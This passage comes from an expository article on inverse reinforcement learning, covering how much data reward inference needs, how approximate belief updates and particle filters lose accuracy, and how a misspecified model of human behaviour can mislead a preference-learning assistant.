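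The proof uses a one-step choice. Suppose a commuter chooses between a train and a bus in 10,000 equally common situations. The assistant knows that the bus is always worth 0 and that the train has the same value θ, between −1 and 1, in every situation. If the commuter always acts optimally and always takes the train, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If they take the bus in even one situation, the two must be equally good, so only θ = 0 is feasible. An assistant that has seen the commuter take the train in 9,999 situations still can't tell whether the feasible set is every value from 0 to 1 or only 0. It needs at least one observation from every situation, even though θ is the only unknown. The same holds if the commuter makes mistakes, provided the total value lost through them lies within known limits.

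The feasible set causes this trouble because it treats a reward that nearly fits the behaviour like one that doesn't fit at all. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with a measure of how badly each reward fits:

Non-compatibility(r) = highest total reward possible under r − total reward of the person's behaviour under r

If the train is worth 1 and the commuter takes the bus in one situation out of 10,000, the non-compatibility is 0.0001. An assistant that never saw that bus trip would make almost no error in judging the reward.

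Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, judges one reward at a time:

1. It explores the environment, without using any reward, to learn what actions lead to.
2. It calculates the average total that the person's recorded trajectories earn under the reward in question.
3. It plans for that reward to estimate the highest total possible.
4. It subtracts the first total from the second and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold.

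*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proved that, with linear structure, estimating the non-compatibility of every reward to within ε takes on the order of H³d/ε² × log(1/δ) human trajectories, each H steps long. This does not depend on the number of states. The system's own exploration takes on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² trajectories.

These numbers can still be large. With ten-step trajectories, 25 features and rewards between −1 and 1, totals lie between −10 and 10. Estimating the non-compatibility to within 1, with 95% probability, then takes about 75,000 human trajectories and 70 million exploratory ones, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. At one trajectory a day, collecting the human data alone would take about 200 years. These are upper limits, and the algorithm may need far fewer trajectories, but the paper includes no experiments. An assistant also can't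 spend millions of days of someone's life exploring. Lazzati and colleagues give a version that uses only recorded data, but its guarantee again depends on the number of states.

The measure needs less data but distinguishes between rewards somewhat less well. The all-zero reward still fits any behaviour perfectly, and dividing a reward by 100 makes it look 100 times as compatible. The measure also gives no information about options the person never chose. In Lazzati and colleagues' example, someone always eats a muffin when they could have had cake or soup. A reward that puts cake slightly above the muffin and soup far below is exactly as compatible as one with cake and soup swapped. The amount of data CATY-IRL needs doesn't depend on the number of states, but it needs a new planning run for every reward it judges, so planning still happens inside the inference.

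### How fast the estimate can improve

The estimate can improve quickly if the designer assumes more about the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies min-max IRL for a person whose reward is a weighted sum of features. It proves that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. The extra error in predicting the person's behaviour, compared with the best prediction any reward of this form could make, falls at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for a comparable measure of fit shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so tightening them tenfold took 100 times as much data instead of ten times.

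When each action's effect is certain and the model of the person is correct, the expected squared error for large n is about λd/n, where d is the number of features, n is the number of trajectories, and λ is the weight on varied choices in the entropy-regularised model. With 25 features and λ = 1, this is 0.025 after 1,000 trajectories, so the typical error is about 0.16. Four times the data halves the typical error, to about 0.08 after 4,000 trajectories. This is the usual rate in statistics, and a matching lower limit shows that no method can do substantially better in this setting. The error measure gives little weight to features that have little influence on behaviour.

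The theorem does not require the person to visit every state, but it has several other conditions:

- Every weight must affect the person's choices, which rules out a weight for wifi if every train has it.
- There must already be enough trajectories, and the number needed rises when some weights barely affect behaviour.
- The trajectories must be independent samples of one fixed policy. Separate commutes by someone with settled habits might come close to this, but a continuous stream in which each day depends on the one before does not.

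If the model of the person is wrong, the estimate still converges at this rate, but to the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones.

The 1/n rate also holds when actions have uncertain effects, but min-max IRL may then need more data than necessary. Maximising the probability of the person's actions might use the data better, but that version of the problem isn't convex. It is still an open question whether any entropy-regularised method can be both as accurate as the data allow and fast enough to run, even for problems with few states.

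## Approximate beliefs: which errors fade and which build up

Even if planning took no time, an assistant with 25 attributes and ten possible weights for each could not store a probability for all 10²⁵ candidate reward functions. It has to store something smaller, such as a separate belief about each weight, a thousand sample rewards or a single best estimate. The exact result of an update usually doesn't fit that smaller form, so the assistant replaces it with an approximation that does. One approximation does little harm, but a long deployment involves thousands of them. Whether their errors build up depends largely on whether the person's reward changes or stays fixed.

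### Why random change makes errors fade

Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, studied systems that track a hidden state that keeps changing at random, such as the traffic on a motorway. They measured the gap between the exact belief p and the approximate belief q by relative entropy:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

This is zero when the two beliefs agree, and large when q gives very little probability to something that p considers likely.

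Suppose a traveller has a 5% chance of switching between price-minded and time-minded before each trip. One assistant is certain that the traveller is price-minded, and another is certain of the opposite. Once they allow for a possible switch, the first gives "price-minded" a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05. Both now give each possibility at least 0.05, so their beliefs overlap by 0.1 in total. The rate of forgetting, k, is the smallest such overlap between any two starting states. Boyen and Koller proved that each random change multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most 1 − k. Observations never increase it on average.

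If each approximation adds an error of at most ε, the expected error can't exceed

ε + (1 − k)ε + (1 − k)²ε + … = ε/k

With ε = 0.01 and k = 0.1, the limit is 0.1, however long the deployment lasts. An unlikely run of purchases can push the error higher for a while, but the error then shrinks.

The rate can be tiny when the hidden state has many parts. If 20 preferences each have a 5% chance of switching, k for all 20 together is at most about one ten-millionth, because two people who differ in all of them would almost never become alike in one step. The limit is then about 100,000, which is too large to be useful. Boyen and Koller showed that k returns to 0.1 if the preferences change independently and the approximate belief also treats them as independent. The rate is lower if the preferences influence one another.

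Errors in the experiments were much smaller than the theory guaranteed. In a model of motorway traffic with ten hidden variables, keeping separate beliefs about two groups of five was 15 times as fast as exact inference, and the error averaged 0.0007 over 1,000 steps with no upward trend. The proven limit on the error was 25 million times the error introduced at each step. The average error rose to 0.13 when the split ignored which variables affected each other.

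### Why a fixed reward lacks this protection

If the traveller never switches, k is zero and old errors don't fade. The upper limit on the error becomes ε + ε + ε + …, which reaches 10 after 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01. The actual error may be smaller, because this limit covers the worst case, in which every approximation errs in the same direction and observations never correct the belief.

Observations often correct the error in an approximate belief. In the ticket example, each purchase moves the log odds that the traveller is price-minded up or down by 1. Suppose a faulty update also lowers them by 0.01 each time. After 1,000 trips, the errors total 10, but a price-minded traveller's purchases have raised the log odds by about 460, so the assistant still concludes that the traveller is price-minded.

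For the commuter whose Rewards A and B predict the same behaviour, observations give no evidence for one over the other. The same errors would still bring the odds to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of one of them. The relative entropy would be about 4.3, which is less than half the ceiling but still a serious error. Approximation is therefore most dangerous for the parts of a reward that behaviour reveals least, such as the weight on wifi when every train has it.

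### Samples that die out

A particle filter represents a belief as a set of N weighted samples, called particles. Here, each particle is a complete candidate reward. After each action, the filter multiplies every particle's weight by the probability of that action under the particle's reward. Eventually a few particles hold nearly all the weight, so the filter resamples. It draws N new particles from the old ones, with probability proportional to weight, and gives them all equal weight. This duplicates good candidates and tends to remove poor ones.

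Copies of a fixed reward stay identical, so the number of distinct rewards can only fall. By contrast, when a filter tracks a moving car, the copies spread out again because each one moves at random.

Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, worked out how quickly particles come to share an ancestor. In the standard form of resampling, two particles have the same parent with a probability of about 1/ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size:

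ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

When all N particles have equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is N, and all the particles descend from a single one after about 2N resamplings on average. A filter with 1,000 particles therefore holds 1,000 copies of one reward after about 2,000 resamplings in which the observations favoured no particle over another. Uneven weights lower the ESS and speed this up.

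If half the particles held Reward A and half Reward B, one of the two would disappear after an average of about 1,400 neutral resamplings. The filter would then assign probability 1 to the other, even though it had survived only by chance.

Misleading evidence can also make a filter lose the true reward. Suppose a price-minded traveller has two weeks of early meetings and buys ten fast tickets. From even odds, the exact probability of "price-minded" falls to 0.000045. A filter with 1,000 particles that resamples after each purchase will probably have no price-minded particles left. After twenty cheap tickets, the exact probability is back above 0.9999, but the filter's is zero, because reweighting and copying existing particles can't recreate a missing candidate.

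With many parameters, the filter may never have included a good set of values. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013) warns that the one set left after repeated resampling is very unlikely to be correct, especially in high-dimensional problems.

Resampling less often slows the loss. Many filters resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, which avoids neutral resampling. But if a filter never resamples, the variance of its estimates usually grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Koskela and colleagues point out, because almost all the weight ends up on a few particles.

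### Bringing lost rewards back

The simplest remedy in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) is to add a small random change to each particle after resampling. This assumes that the reward drifts slowly, so old errors can fade. But the changes accumulate and can make the filter much too uncertain. If the ticket assistant assumes a 5% chance that the person's preference switches before each trip, its probability for "price-minded" levels off at about 0.97, even after a thousand cheap tickets in a row. Without that assumption, ten in a row would take it above 0.9999. The same forgetting helps an assistant keep up when people's wants do change.

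A filter can instead use rejuvenation, which proposes a new reward for a particle and checks it against everything the person has done so far. This can restore a lost reward without assuming any drift, but the assistant has to store the whole history and replay it. Replaying it after each of 1,000 actions takes about 500,000 likelihood calculations per particle, and ten times as many actions take a hundred times as many calculations. In problems with long-term consequences, each new candidate reward also requires planning.

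A short summary of the history, such as the ticket assistant's running count, avoids the replay. This works less well when the summary depends on hidden states that the filter has to estimate. In that case, according to *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, rejuvenation reduces the loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it.

Other repairs work only for hidden quantities that change over time. *Scalable Bayesian inference for time-discretised Markov jump processes via exchangeable particle Gibbs* (2026) still describes the loss of distinct ancestors as a problem over long periods. It uses backward sampling, which can give a particle a different ancestor at the previous time step. A particle with a fixed reward can only have ancestors with that same reward, so backward sampling can't restore a reward that no particle has any more.

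### Sequential inverse plan search

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a particle filter for inferring goals, which are reward functions that give reward only when the person reaches a certain outcome. The method, sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), assumes that people plan a limited distance ahead, carry out that partial plan and then plan again. Each particle holds a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

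1. The algorithm draws goals from a starting belief.
2. When a new observation arrives, it extends only those plans that don't yet reach the current step. This avoids solving the whole problem for every goal in advance.
3. It reweights each particle by how well the plan predicted the observation.
4. If the effective sample size is too low, it resamples and rejuvenates. It may propose a goal that seems close to the person's current position, which can bring back a discarded goal, or it may replan from around the point where the person departed from the predicted path.

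The table compares SIPS with a Bayesian IRL method that plans over the full set of states for each goal. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the behaviour.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS accuracy | Bayesian IRL accuracy | SIPS seconds per step | Bayesian IRL seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
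| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

Bayesian IRL did best on the taxi task, which has only 125 states. It scored at or near chance on two of the three larger tasks, mainly because its planning had not converged. A version that knew in advance which states the agent would visit was about as accurate as SIPS or better. SIPS's gain therefore comes from planning with less computation. The results are little evidence of whether rejuvenation works over long periods, because the runs in the table didn't use it and the behaviour came from simulated agents in short tasks. On behaviour from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of maze cases and 73% of word cases.

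SIPS needs a finite list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) avoids considering the whole list by proposing new goals after every action. In its task, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer guesses which of 145 to 807 possible words it is. The algorithm uses letter statistics to suggest words that would complete a partial stack. It then checks each word against all the actions so far and corrects for how likely the algorithm was to suggest that word.

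| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability given to the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over every word | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| New proposals, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| New proposals, 10 particles | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
| New proposals, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Letter statistics alone, 10 particles | 0.0008 | 0.139 | 0.073 |

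The sampled versions gave the true word slightly more probability than exact inference did, probably because the letter statistics favoured the right words in many of the 16 test scenarios. Using more particles hardly changed the average but made individual runs much more consistent, which matters because an assistant serving one person gets only one run. Sampling also fails for goals that the proposer rarely generates. When the word was "chump", exact inference gave it substantial probability by the tenth action, while the two-particle version mostly missed it until the twelfth and last action.

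Checking every new proposal against the full history makes the total running time grow with the square of the number of actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that reusing earlier calculations kept the growth closer to linear in practice. Discarding old observations would guarantee linear time but lose the evidence they contain.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a further successor, an assistant that reduces uncertainty about a person's goal by using a spoken instruction as well as actions. In a maze task, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.31 from actions alone. The assistant avoids sampling errors by keeping a probability for every goal, which is possible only when there are few goals.

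### Errors that more data cannot remove

More particles or more computing time can reduce the errors described so far, but not the error that arises when no candidate reward function describes the person correctly. Suppose one trip in ten is a long journey, a traveller gets an extra 0.1 reward from having a table on those trips, and the assistant's model has no attribute for this preference. If the assistant picks a seat without a table on every long journey, the traveller loses 10 over 1,000 trips and 100 over 10,000. Even with exact updating, the assistant can grow more confident in the wrong reward function when its model is wrong.

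Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, derived a regret bound that includes such mismatches. They start with a behaviour foundation model, which has learned policies in advance for all rewards that are weighted sums of its d features. Their algorithm then finds the weights for a new task by trying policies and observing the rewards. This is easier than IRL, where the learner never sees the reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after n episodes is at most

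d√n + ζdn + ξn√(dn)

Here ζ limits how far the true reward differs from the best weighted sum, and ξ limits the error in the model's forecasts of future features. If both are zero, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. A constant ζ adds a term that grows linearly with the number of episodes. With d = 25, ζ = 0.01 and ξ = 0, the first two terms are 250 and 25 after 100 episodes, 2,500 each after 10,000, and 25,000 and 250,000 after a million. A mismatch that hardly matters in a short trial can therefore dominate the bound in a long deployment.

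The third term grows even faster than n, so it must overstate the loss in the long run, because the loss from a single episode is bounded. Rupf and colleagues call one step in its derivation crude.

In simulations with three kinds of robot, the algorithm matched a reference policy within five episodes. The reference learned from 50,000 labelled states but used the same features and pretrained policies as the algorithm. The comparison shows that the algorithm finds good weights quickly, but it doesn't measure how much performance both lost through a shared mismatch.

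### Keeping only one estimate

Streaming gradient methods such as Li and Burdick's keep a single estimate, so they have no particles to lose, and new data keep pulling the estimate back. For the traveller who buys the cheap ticket 70% of the time, a constant error of 0.05 in the gradient moves the estimate from about 0.85 to about 1.10, where it stays, so the error neither fades nor builds up.

Random errors can average out if the steps shrink at the right rate. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (2014) gives the usual conditions that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Steps proportional to 1/n satisfy both. But where behaviour carries no information about a parameter, nothing pulls the estimate back towards the right value, and a constant gradient error can move it without limit under these conditions.

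An assistant that keeps a single estimate also can't tell when to be cautious. Suppose it is 60% sure that a traveller is price-minded, and a flexible ticket is worth 1.8 to either kind of traveller. With the usual values of 2 for the ticket the traveller prefers and 1 for the other, the cheap ticket has an expected value of 1.6 and the fast ticket 1.4. The flexible ticket is the best choice, but an assistant that kept only the most probable reward would buy the cheap one. Keeping the average reward would fix this decision, but the assistant still couldn't tell whether it was worth asking the traveller first.

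The maze assistant that takes instructions shows the benefit of keeping the whole belief. When a person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the one that leads to both gems the person might want.

As a compromise, Rupf and colleagues' algorithm stores one estimate of the weights and a d × d matrix that records how uncertain the estimate is in each direction. For 25 weights, the matrix has only 625 entries, and it would show that the weight on wifi was still unknown. When the system starts from a Gaussian belief and observes rewards with Gaussian noise, the estimate and matrix describe the belief exactly. When it observes choices instead, the Boltzmann formula gives a belief that is not Gaussian, so each update again introduces a small error.

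## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

The ticket assistant assumes that a price-minded traveller buys the cheap ticket with probability 0.73 and a time-minded one with probability 0.27. If real travellers behave differently, its model of the traveller is misspecified.

### How more data can make an assistant surely wrong

Suppose the assistant lists the cheap ticket first. A time-minded traveller clicks the top ticket without looking on 45% of trips and follows the Boltzmann formula on the rest. They buy the cheap ticket on about 60% of trips (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.27).

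The assistant's model of the traveller leaves out this habit. Each cheap purchase adds 1 to the assistant's log odds that the traveller is price-minded, and each fast purchase subtracts 1, so the log odds rise by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per trip on average. After 100 trips they reach about 20, so the assistant assigns the correct reward function a probability of about two in a billion.

In a short deployment, the assistant may infer the right preference by chance. After ten trips, about 17% of travellers with this habit would have bought more fast tickets than cheap ones, which would lead the assistant towards the right answer. That share falls below 2% after 100 trips and to almost zero after 1,000.

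The clicks contain enough information to identify the correct reward. An assistant that knew about the habit would expect a price-minded traveller to buy the cheap ticket on 85% of trips. It would still count each fast purchase as a full point towards "time-minded", but each cheap purchase as only 0.35 of a point the other way. Sixty cheap tickets and forty fast ones would give odds of about 140 million to 1 in favour of the correct reward.

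The mistaken assistant also does more harm than the traveller's habit. If the right ticket is worth 2 and the wrong one 1, the traveller's own clicking loses an average of 0.6 per trip, while an assistant that always buys the cheap ticket loses 1. Sakaue's 2026 method for repeated choices would avoid this because it guarantees an average loss close to the person's own, whatever pattern their errors follow.

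The general rule uses relative entropy, the measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Let b be the person's real choice frequencies. On average, each observation changes the log odds of reward r against reward r′ by

D(b‖prediction under r′) − D(b‖prediction under r)

For the traveller, this is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20 in favour of "price-minded". If the person's behaviour is stable and the list of candidates is finite, the belief concentrates on whichever reward best predicts the behaviour under the wrong model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe a learner with unlimited data as settling on a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour when combined with its own model of the person.

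A more flexible reward function can hide the error. An assistant that estimates a single number θ, the extra value of the cheap ticket, would arrive at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, when the true value is −1. Its estimate would still predict the 60% exactly, so testing it on later purchases would not reveal the error.

### The sceptics' case

Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that this difficulty would remain even with perfect data. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

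Christiano calls the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair" because a system needs it to know which parts of the person's behaviour to drop, and so do better than they do. A system that only needs to match the person can copy them, and a more accurate model of their behaviour makes it a better copy. A perfect copy of the traveller, though, would still buy the cheap ticket on 60% of trips.

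Most IRL methods model human error very simply, for example as random choice that favours better actions. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with some noise added. He expects that fully describing how people depart from rationality will be as hard as fully describing their behaviour. Testing error models by their predictive accuracy doesn't reveal which decisions were mistakes, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward, as shown earlier.

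Christiano concedes that the approach works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that it extends to designing a city or running a company.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes more practical ways the model can be wrong. A system may misjudge what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. A system may also misjudge what counts as an action. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reflects the pilot's values. If software labels the actions in video, its labels would determine the answer without anyone having examined the question.

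They also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she did finish, the model treated the whole sequence as noise and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the first model would have been most wrong about Alice's preferences when a reminder could have helped her.

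Long-term plans make it harder to infer a person's reward function when they extend beyond the period recorded. Internet services hold many short records of different people, which are poor evidence about plans. If a candidate's support rises by two points between polls of different voters, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched to the candidate and 4% away. Following one person for longer helps, but the record can still have systematic gaps. A service might log a student's reading every evening but have no record of the exam the reading was for.

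Even a complete record of behaviour may favour the wrong explanation. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%, so a system that selects for predictive accuracy picks the first model.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that details of a person's behaviour would reveal the goal, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who enjoy reading. They call this reasonable, but point out that simple models have outperformed better-motivated ones before, as when models that predicted each word from the few before it did better for years than models that used grammatical structure. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which in the example are those about day 100, and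 working hardest on them.

### When a small error stays small

These arguments show that a wrong model can mislead, but not how wrong it has to be. Hong and colleagues tried to bound the error in the inferred reward by the error in the human model, measured by relative entropy.

Their first theorem applies to problems with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. In their example, people with one extreme reward are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the one in the data. The interval is so narrow that their overall behaviour barely changes. But the recorded action is now strong evidence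 for the extreme reward, and inference based on the assumed model doesn't take this into account.

Such a person needs a quirk at exactly the actions that the system happened to record, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. Their second theorem excludes it by assuming strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Then

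expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy between the person's policy and the model

The average is over the states the person visits. If the model improves, the guaranteed accuracy of the reward improves in proportion. For a Boltzmann-rational ticket buyer with θ between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2, so the squared error is at most about ten times the relative entropy.

Hong and colleagues explain the assumption with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They add that some simple navigation problems break the assumption. The traveller who clicks without looking also breaks it, despite passing the ice-cream test. However much this traveller values speed, their probability of buying the cheap ticket never falls below 0.45. The curve flattens out towards that floor, so it bends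 upwards where the assumption requires it to bend downwards. The theorem therefore doesn't cover clicking without looking, which is a very ordinary habit.

Hong and colleagues also work out what the theorem implies for myopia, where the person's discount factor γₚ is lower than the model's γₘ. With |A| actions and rewards of at most R in size, the average relative entropy is at most

2 |A| R (γₘ − γₚ) / [(1 − γₘ)(1 − γₚ)]

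The same error in the assumed discount factor γ matters more when people look further ahead. With four actions and rewards up to 1, assuming 0.90 when the person's true factor is 0.86 gives a limit of about 23. Assuming 0.99 when the true factor is 0.95 gives a limit of 640, because distant rewards count for more. A reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.61 at γ = 0.99 and 0.08 at γ = 0.95.

Both limits apply to the behaviour, and the limit on the squared reward error is 2/c times as large. Their numerical values are too loose to be reassuring, since a model that treated all four actions as equally likely would have a relative entropy of at most log 4, or about 1.4, from any behaviour. The bound is more useful for showing that the error shrinks to zero as the gap closes. But near γ = 0.99, the discount factor would have to be correct to within about a millionth to bring the bound down to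 0.1. A longer deployment doesn't tighten the bound, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of observations.

The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, the only unknown was the reward for reaching a distant goal, while a nearer stopping point gave a known reward of 1. The simulated people either underestimated their 30% chance of slipping or were too short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward rose steadily but less than proportionally with the relative entropy. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. There the unknown was the pad's horizontal position, and the simulated pilots misjudged how much power they needed.

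Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Starting from a model of near-optimal play, they mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. As the model came closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell, and no small modelling error caused a very large reward error.

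This is evidence that ordinary biases needn't be disastrous, but the test was easy. There was only one number to infer, so reward shaping could not cause ambiguity. Each improved model was also a blend of the old model and the correct one. Someone refining a model of a real person doesn't know the correct model, and may fix one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

### Why Skalse and Abate reach a harsher conclusion

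Skalse and Abate (2023) studied which errors in the human model leave the conclusions intact. The Boltzmann model is fairly robust. It can have the wrong β and still yield a reward that ranks every policy correctly. It also identifies the best policies for anyone who has some chance of taking any action but is most likely to take the best ones.

The second result explains where the ticket assistant fails. If the time-minded traveller clicked without looking on 30% of trips, they would buy the cheap ticket 49% of the time, and the assistant would eventually become certain of the correct reward. At 33%, they would buy it 51% of the time, and the assistant would eventually become certain of the wrong reward. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification.

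Neither model is guaranteed to identify the best policies if it has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics (its assumptions about what actions lead to). In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values for these would give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one on the scale from 0 to 1 that measures how differently two rewards rank policies. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly unrelated.

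For example, the commuter with Reward A values the direct train at 5 and the route via the junction at 5.6, with a true discount factor of 0.9. If the assistant assumes 0.89, it might infer a reward of 94.6 for the local train and −100 for the onward train. The junction route is then worth 94.6 − 89 = 5.6, which explains the behaviour perfectly. At the true discount factor, the same inferred rewards make the route worth 94.6 − 90 = 4.6, so the assistant would conclude that the direct train is better.

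The example works only because the inferred rewards are huge and almost cancel. If no reward could exceed 10 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of the junction route by at most 0.1, too little to reverse the order. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows every reward function, including those with huge rewards. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that the best fit is not unique in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold.

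The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Suppose one traveller values the cheap ticket 0.001 more than the fast one, and another values the fast ticket 0.001 more. The first buys the cheap ticket on 50.025% of trips and the second on 49.975%. Their reward parameters are almost equal, but their rewards are 1 apart on the ranking scale, which is the maximum distance.

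This helps to explain another of the 2024 theorems, which shows that an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can move the inferred reward almost the full length of the scale. The theorem applies to any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. For the two travellers, the ranking scale exaggerates the danger, because the wrong ticket is worse by only 0.001. The scale is the better measure if a powerful optimiser will search for the outcome that scores highest under the inferred reward, because a reward that ranks outcomes in reverse would then lead to the worst one available.

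In practice, much depends on which rewards the system can represent. A ticket assistant with a few bounded weights is closer to Hong and colleagues' assumptions, while a neural network with a free adjustment for every state is closer to Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the restricted set has to contain the true reward, because leaving it out introduces another misspecification.

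### Modelling a known bias

Psychologists have documented many biases that a designer could build into the model. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tests how much this helps. It represents each bias as a change to the equation that defines Q. For example, a short-sighted person has a lower discount factor, and one with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are. The paper then simulates people with each bias in 20 random decision problems and calculates exact beliefs over 64 candidate rewards.

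Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than not learning at all. Each belief is scored by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. The ticket assistant starts by giving each reward probability 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69. After 100 trips its log loss is 20, whereas it would have stayed at 0.69 if the assistant had ignored every click.

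In many cases, a system that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results support Hong and colleagues' view that partial improvements to the model are worth making.

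Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour, if the bias is modelled correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, and inferring their reward gave an average log loss of 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a uniform guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The log loss for these drivers was 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about one half.

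All these people were simulated, each with one bias chosen by the researchers. Real people have several biases at once, some of them still unknown. Chan and colleagues used simulation partly because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. They also say that a system needs a precise model to gain the extra information from biased behaviour, and that a rough model only limits the damage.

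### Options the person never considered

The human model also makes an assumption about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger bag will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

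The same can happen with tickets. If an employer's booking site hides the cheap tickets, a price-minded traveller will buy a fast one every time. After ten trips, an assistant that assumes both kinds were on offer will put the odds at 22,000 to 1 in favour of "time-minded". If it had known there was only one option, it would correctly have learned nothing from the purchases.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four grid worlds, with 24 cases for each kind of error. The table shows average regret, measured against a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative figure means the mistaken robot did better.

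| Options the robot assumes | Could the person have chosen the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In these cases, the person picked the best of their poor options, but every option on the robot's list was better. The robot therefore treated the choice as the worst available and inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

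Swapping the options the robot assumes with those the person has turns the error in the first row into the error in the second and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors cancel on average if both arrangements are equally likely and the person would make the same choice either way. They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a robot that assumes too many options can still be badly wrong, as it is about the peanut shopper and the traveller with the restricted booking site.

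### Learning the biases from data

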